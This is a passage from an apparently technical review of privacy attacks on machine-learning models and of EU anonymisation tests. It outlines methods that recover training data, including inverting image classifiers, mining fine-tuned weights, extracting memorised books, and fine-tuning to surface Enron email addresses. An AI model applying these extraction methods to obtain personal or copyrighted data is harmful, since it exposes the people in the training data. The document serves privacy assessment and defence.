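Both defences protect against an informed attacker with any prior over the data, and therefore also against outsiders and membership attackers. Noisy gradient training works for neural networks and protects every intermediate version of the model. Adding noise to the sums requires a model with a small sufficient statistic and known limits on the data, but it allows unlimited draws, as does the private description of the posterior that Chen and colleagues propose. Both guarantees apply to single records, so they are weaker for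 a person with several records unless the developer limits each person's combined influence. Without that limit, if someone contributed ten photographs, a pure guarantee of $\varepsilon$ per photograph weakens to $10\varepsilon$ for the person. Like private posterior draws, neither defence hides totals over the whole dataset.

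## Do the attacks work on today's large models, and how are releases tested?

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published attack that recovers training records from a large language model by working backwards from its weights. Such attacks have succeeded on small classifiers that developers train on top of large image models. Researchers who run a large language model and read its output have recovered far more, including a near-perfect copy of a whole novel. European regulators expect developers to document tests before calling a model anonymous, but have not said how sensitive the tests must be.

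### Classifiers built on large image models

Many developers train only a small classifier on the output of a public encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Oz and colleagues attacked classifiers with about 385,000 parameters, each trained on 100 pictures of food or of wildlife. They used the KKT equation to recover the embeddings, then searched for a picture to match each embedding when passed through the encoder. The search takes about half an hour per picture on one graphics processor.

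Working with embeddings makes the problem much smaller. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, while its embedding has 768. With 100 embeddings and their multipliers, the attacker must solve for 76,900 unknowns and has about five times as many equations.

Oz and colleagues examined the 40 closest matches for each classifier. With two of the four encoders, many clearly resembled training pictures. With OpenAI's CLIP encoder, some results showed only the right kind of object. The attack on CLIP also used the lengths of the real embeddings, which an attacker would not know. The attack did not require overtrained classifiers. In one test, the number of good reconstructions levelled off after about 2,000 training steps, while accuracy on new pictures kept rising until 10,000.

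All the classifiers used weight decay, and the largest training set had 2,000 pictures. The attack did poorly on classifiers with a single linear layer, whose 769 parameters give just enough equations for one record. However, Balle and colleagues proved that an informed attacker can recover a missing record's embedding from a linear classifier.

### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuned models are probably good targets for an attacker because their starting weights are often public. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* that a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, while its fine-tuning data may take up less than a gigabyte.

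They do not try to write the training texts from scratch. Text consists of tokens (words or parts of words), and an attacker cannot nudge a token slightly along a gradient as with a pixel. Tian and colleagues did recover short sentences from a small language model, so this obstacle is not absolute. Morris and colleagues instead search a pool of public text for a set $B$ whose gradients point in the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights, from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_f$:

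$$\max_B\;-\sum_{x\in B}\nabla\ell(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0).$$

The paper omits the minus sign, but training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. The attacker needs both sets of weights, as well as details of the training, such as the optimiser.

In one test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, to sort 10,000 news items into four topics. The attack did not recover any of these items, but it found a useful substitute by selecting 1,000 Wikipedia passages, which the fine-tuned model then labelled. A new model trained on these passages was 80% accurate on news, compared with 66% for one trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% for one trained on the real data.

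They also attacked versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Here they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For the larger model, the selected texts gave 2.30, random texts 3.31 and the real data 2.01. For the smaller one, the selected texts gave 2.61, but choosing the most predictable texts gave 2.63, so using the weights barely helped. The selected texts were also hardly more similar to the real data than random ones were, with both scoring about 1.33 on a distance based on sentence embeddings.

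*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) recovers the proportions of a fine-tuning dataset, such as the share of sports stories among news items. The attacker needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and labelled examples from the same source. The method blends the two sets of weights to create intermediate models, then measures how strongly examples of each category would push each blend towards the final weights. On two models of roughly 100 million parameters, the average error per category was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2 small, compared with 0.154 from assuming equal proportions. Counting the examples that a membership test flagged gave errors of 0.063 and 0.141 respectively. Much of this information was therefore available without inversion.

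Other methods recover the subject of the fine-tuning data. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a model to describe in words how fine-tuning changed it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the internal activity of the original and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of random text, and amplifies the difference to generate text like the fine-tuning data. *Diff Mining* (2026) needs only the two models' scores for possible next tokens.

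Developers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. *MineGrad* (2026) recovers data from adapter training, but the attacker must first tamper with the base model and the adapter, so someone who only downloads a finished adapter cannot use this attack.

### Which assumptions fail for large models

The equation behind most inversion attacks requires training to have nearly converged. Oz and colleagues trained their classifiers for 10,000 passes over the data, while Morris and colleagues fine-tuned their models for three, which is much closer to normal practice. As described earlier, GPT-2's gradient hardly fell during training.

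The equation also assumes that the weights are a weighted sum of the records' gradients. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter separately, so the total change is not such a sum. In Morris and colleagues' tests on the smaller Llama model, the selected texts gave a perplexity of 1.97 when the target was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, 2.15 with Adam and 2.44 with AdamW, a version with weight decay. Weight decay probably hides part of the signal here because it moves the weights for reasons unrelated to the fine-tuning records, although it helped the attacks on small networks by making their equation hold.

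Unknown starting weights and the number of records are obstacles mainly to recovering data from the original training run, where the training sets are so large that the weights cannot hold all of their contents. A fine-tuned model may have far more parameters than there are unknowns, but nobody seems to have found a search method that exploits this at the scale of today's large models. The maximum-margin theorem does not cover modern language models, because it excludes the skip connections they use.

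### Running the model

An attacker with the weights can also run the model and see what it produces. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They gave each model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

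$$p=\prod_{t=51}^{100}\Pr(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}).$$

They counted a passage as extracted if $p$ was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. They repeated this test every ten characters through the whole book.

Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was the main exception. Passages that it would reproduce with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book, and passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 43%. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, coverage was below 0.4%. The same model had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, so an average would have hidden this difference between books. Cooper and colleagues got the model to produce nearly all of *Harry Potter* from just the book's first few words.

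This attack needs only next-token probabilities, which a hosted service could also return. Measuring coverage requires the real book, so it is a test for auditors and copyright holders. Someone without the book can still generate its text, but cannot be sure that the text is real.

To check for false positives, Cooper and colleagues tested books published after the models' training. In one of these books, no passage had a probability above one in a quadrillion, except the copyright notice and popular quotations. Passing the 0.1% threshold is therefore very strong evidence that a passage was memorised. A passage that fails may still be in the weights, because longer openings of up to 800 tokens revealed more memorised text.

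Some memorised information appears only after further training. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught six models with 0.1 to 4 billion parameters to associate names with email addresses from the energy company Enron. They then trained the models on unrelated text, which made the addresses harder to retrieve. The attacker prompts the model for addresses, then fine-tunes it on the answers to which it assigns the highest probability, none of which has to be correct.

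This recovered 6 to 21 more addresses out of 100, even though the attacker had no real addresses to train on. In one comparison, recovery rose from 42% to 63% on a model that had seen the addresses. The same adapter produced no gain on a matching model that had not seen them, so the attack did more than teach the model how Enron formed its addresses. The attack worked much less well when names and answers were paired at random, or after a procedure designed to make the model forget.

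| Attack | Parameters | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting an image classifier | 385,000 | Classifier weights and public encoder | Recognisable versions of some of 100 pictures | Similarity to real embeddings |
| Selecting substitute texts | 355 million to 3 billion | Weights before and after fine-tuning, public text | 1,000 useful texts | Performance of a model trained on them |
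| Estimating data proportions | About 100 million | Weights before and after fine-tuning, labelled examples | Shares of 3 to 10 categories | Average error per category |
| Continuing a book | 70 billion | Token probabilities, part of the book | From under 0.4% of a book to nearly all of it | Probability of the exact next 50 tokens |
| Fine-tuning, then asking | 0.1 to 4 billion | Token probabilities, ability to fine-tune | 6 to 21 more of 100 addresses | Correct address in the answer |

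Only the first three attacks work out the data from the numbers in the weights, while the last two run the model as a program. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) makes the same division, describing attacks that recover data from models as working from outputs or internal representations.

### When is a model anonymous in Europe?

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous data, so a developer who can show that a model is anonymous can publish it much more freely. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, set out a standard for this in Opinion 28/2024. As Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, the likelihood of extracting personal data, directly or through queries, must be insignificant for every person in the training data. The opinion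 lists membership inference and reconstruction among the attacks that developers could test, and states that passing such tests is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted on 7 July 2026, cover anonymous data in general, including AI models. Once final, they will replace a 2014 opinion, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The public consultation closed on 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). No later version seems to have appeared by early December, and Brännvall and colleagues still used the consultation text in November. The law firm SKW Schwarz (2026) notes that EU negotiators are also discussing changes to the GDPR that may affect the definition of personal data.

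Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one recipient and personal for another. An organisation can assess each recipient's knowledge and resources, or take a simplified approach that ignores differences between recipients. Brännvall and colleagues consider the simplified approach the natural choice for published weights, since anyone may obtain them.

The draft proposes testing whether a release reveals something about a person by comparing it with a version produced without that person's records. Suppose a developer publishes the average of 2, 4 and 9. Someone who already knows the 2 and the 4 can work out the 9, but could not do so from an average made without it. If the 9 is a sensitive fact about a person, the average is personal data for anyone who knows the other two numbers, though it may be anonymous for someone who doesn't.

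Retraining a large model once for each person, leaving out that person's records, would cost far too much. Training is also random, so two models can differ even when trained on the same data. Assessors therefore use membership tests, which compare how the model behaves on training records and on similar records that the developer randomly set aside. Brännvall and colleagues recommend running the test before release, while the developer still has the data. Once the developer has deleted the original data, nobody can repeat the comparison if someone later asks for their data to be erased.

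Membership tests usually examine outputs, and Brännvall and colleagues acknowledge that these tests do not cover everything that released weights expose. In their reading of the draft, developers should consider any published attack that a recipient could run or pay someone else to run. For open weights, this would include the fine-tuning attack by Li and colleagues, which raised recovery from 42% with prompting alone to 63%. A developer who tested that model only by prompting would have missed the increase.

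The draft allows for indirect evidence, such as a small model and similar accuracy on training data and new data. Brännvall and colleagues describe a hospital that uses this evidence to justify publishing a logistic regression with a handful of coefficients, trained on several thousand patients. The argument is reasonable for most recipients, since so few numbers cannot describe so many people. But an attacker who knew every other patient's data could still work out the last patient's from the exact coefficients, so the hospital has to explain why no recipient could know that much.

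### What a failed attack can miss

An attack may find nothing only because it is too weak. Brännvall and colleagues therefore want assessors to validate their tests as laboratories do, by trying them on cases with known answers and stating the smallest leak they can reliably detect.

In their example, a membership test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, and the assessor applies it to 1,000 training records. If the model leaks nothing, the expected number of flags is one. The chance of three or more is 8.0%, and the chance of four or more is 1.9%. With the usual 5% cut-off, the assessor can report a leak only if the test flags at least four records.

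Now suppose a share $\pi$ of the records leak and the test detects each of these with probability $r$. The probability that it flags a randomly chosen training record is

$$q=\pi r+(1-\pi)\times0.001.$$

The chance of at least four flags reaches 95% when $q$ is about 0.77%. If the test detects every leaking record, this corresponds to $\pi=0.67\%$, or about seven people. The limit rises to between 13 and 14 people if the test detects half of the leaking records, and to 68 if it detects a tenth. The assessor cannot know $r$ without validating the test, for example by planting artificial records in the training data and counting how many the test finds.

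The next table gives the limit for other test sizes and false-positive rates, when the test detects every leaking record.

| Training records tested | False-positive rate | Flags needed | Smallest leak reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 16 | 13.1 records (1.31%) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4 | 6.7 records (0.67%) |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 records (0.30%) |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 16 | 13.1 records (0.13%) |
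| 100,000 | 0.1% | 118 | 36.4 records (0.036%) |

A larger test can detect leaks that affect a smaller percentage of people, but it can also miss more exposed people. This is a problem because the draft requires the risk to be insignificant for each person. Even a test without false positives cannot reliably detect a single exposed person among 1,000 if the assessor knows only the average leak rate.

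After the test, the assessor can instead give an upper limit on the number of leaking records. If the test flagged one record, the 95% upper limit on the expected number of flags is 4.7. Subtracting the one expected by chance leaves at most 3.7 leaking records, if the test detects them all. Real tests are less precise because the assessor also has to estimate the false-positive rate. If the test flagged one of 1,000 records that were not used in training, the assessor would need seven flags among the training records, instead of four, to conclude that any leaked.

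An average can also hide the people most at risk. Brännvall and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attack identified 4% of all training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. They recommend reporting results for the most exposed records separately and choosing the attack and thresholds before seeing any results.

Differential privacy avoids these problems because its guarantee also covers future attacks, which matters because a developer cannot withdraw released weights. But Brännvall and colleagues point out that the draft does not mention differential privacy, and they know of no data protection authority that has said which values of $\varepsilon$ are small enough. At $\varepsilon=1$, an attacker's belief that someone was in the data can rise from 1% to 2.7%, and whether that change is significant is a legal question.

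### Testing posterior draws

Brännvall and colleagues do not discuss posterior draws, and there seems to be no published guidance on testing them. But the draft's comparison is easier to apply to draws than to a neural network. Dividing the posterior by the likelihood of one record $x$ gives the posterior without $x$, up to a constant, so an assessor can estimate that posterior by weighting each draw $\theta$ by $1/l(\theta,x)$. These estimates become unreliable when a record has a large effect on the posterior. Such records are often the most exposed, so for each one the assessor should rerun the sampler without it.

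The result depends on how many draws the developer publishes. In the Gaussian mean model, suppose that one of 434 people has the value 1 and the other values sum to zero. An attacker who knows the other values tests whether that person was included, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attacker would detect the person about 0.12% of the time from one draw, 6% from 1,000 draws and 96% from 10,000, the minimum that posteriordb requires. A test on one draw would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether publishing 10,000 is safe. According to the draft, several releases from the same data can together reveal more than each does alone, so a developer who publishes draws in batches should test them all together.

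Simple Bayesian models could also help validate leakage tests. Brännvall and colleagues note that, for neural networks, assessors have no independent measure of the true leakage to check a test against. In the Gaussian model, a formula gives the best possible detection rate, so an assessor can see how close a test comes to it. A test that does well there might still fail on a Bayesian neural network, whose draws may come from a poor approximation of the posterior.

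A release can pass this comparison even when Wynne's attack succeeds, because removing one of 434 families hardly changes the average test score that the attack recovers, and the draft accepts inferences that would be the same without the person's data. In Hanada and colleagues' clinic with three patients, removing one patient changes the totals enough to reveal that patient's record, so releasing such totals would fail the comparison.
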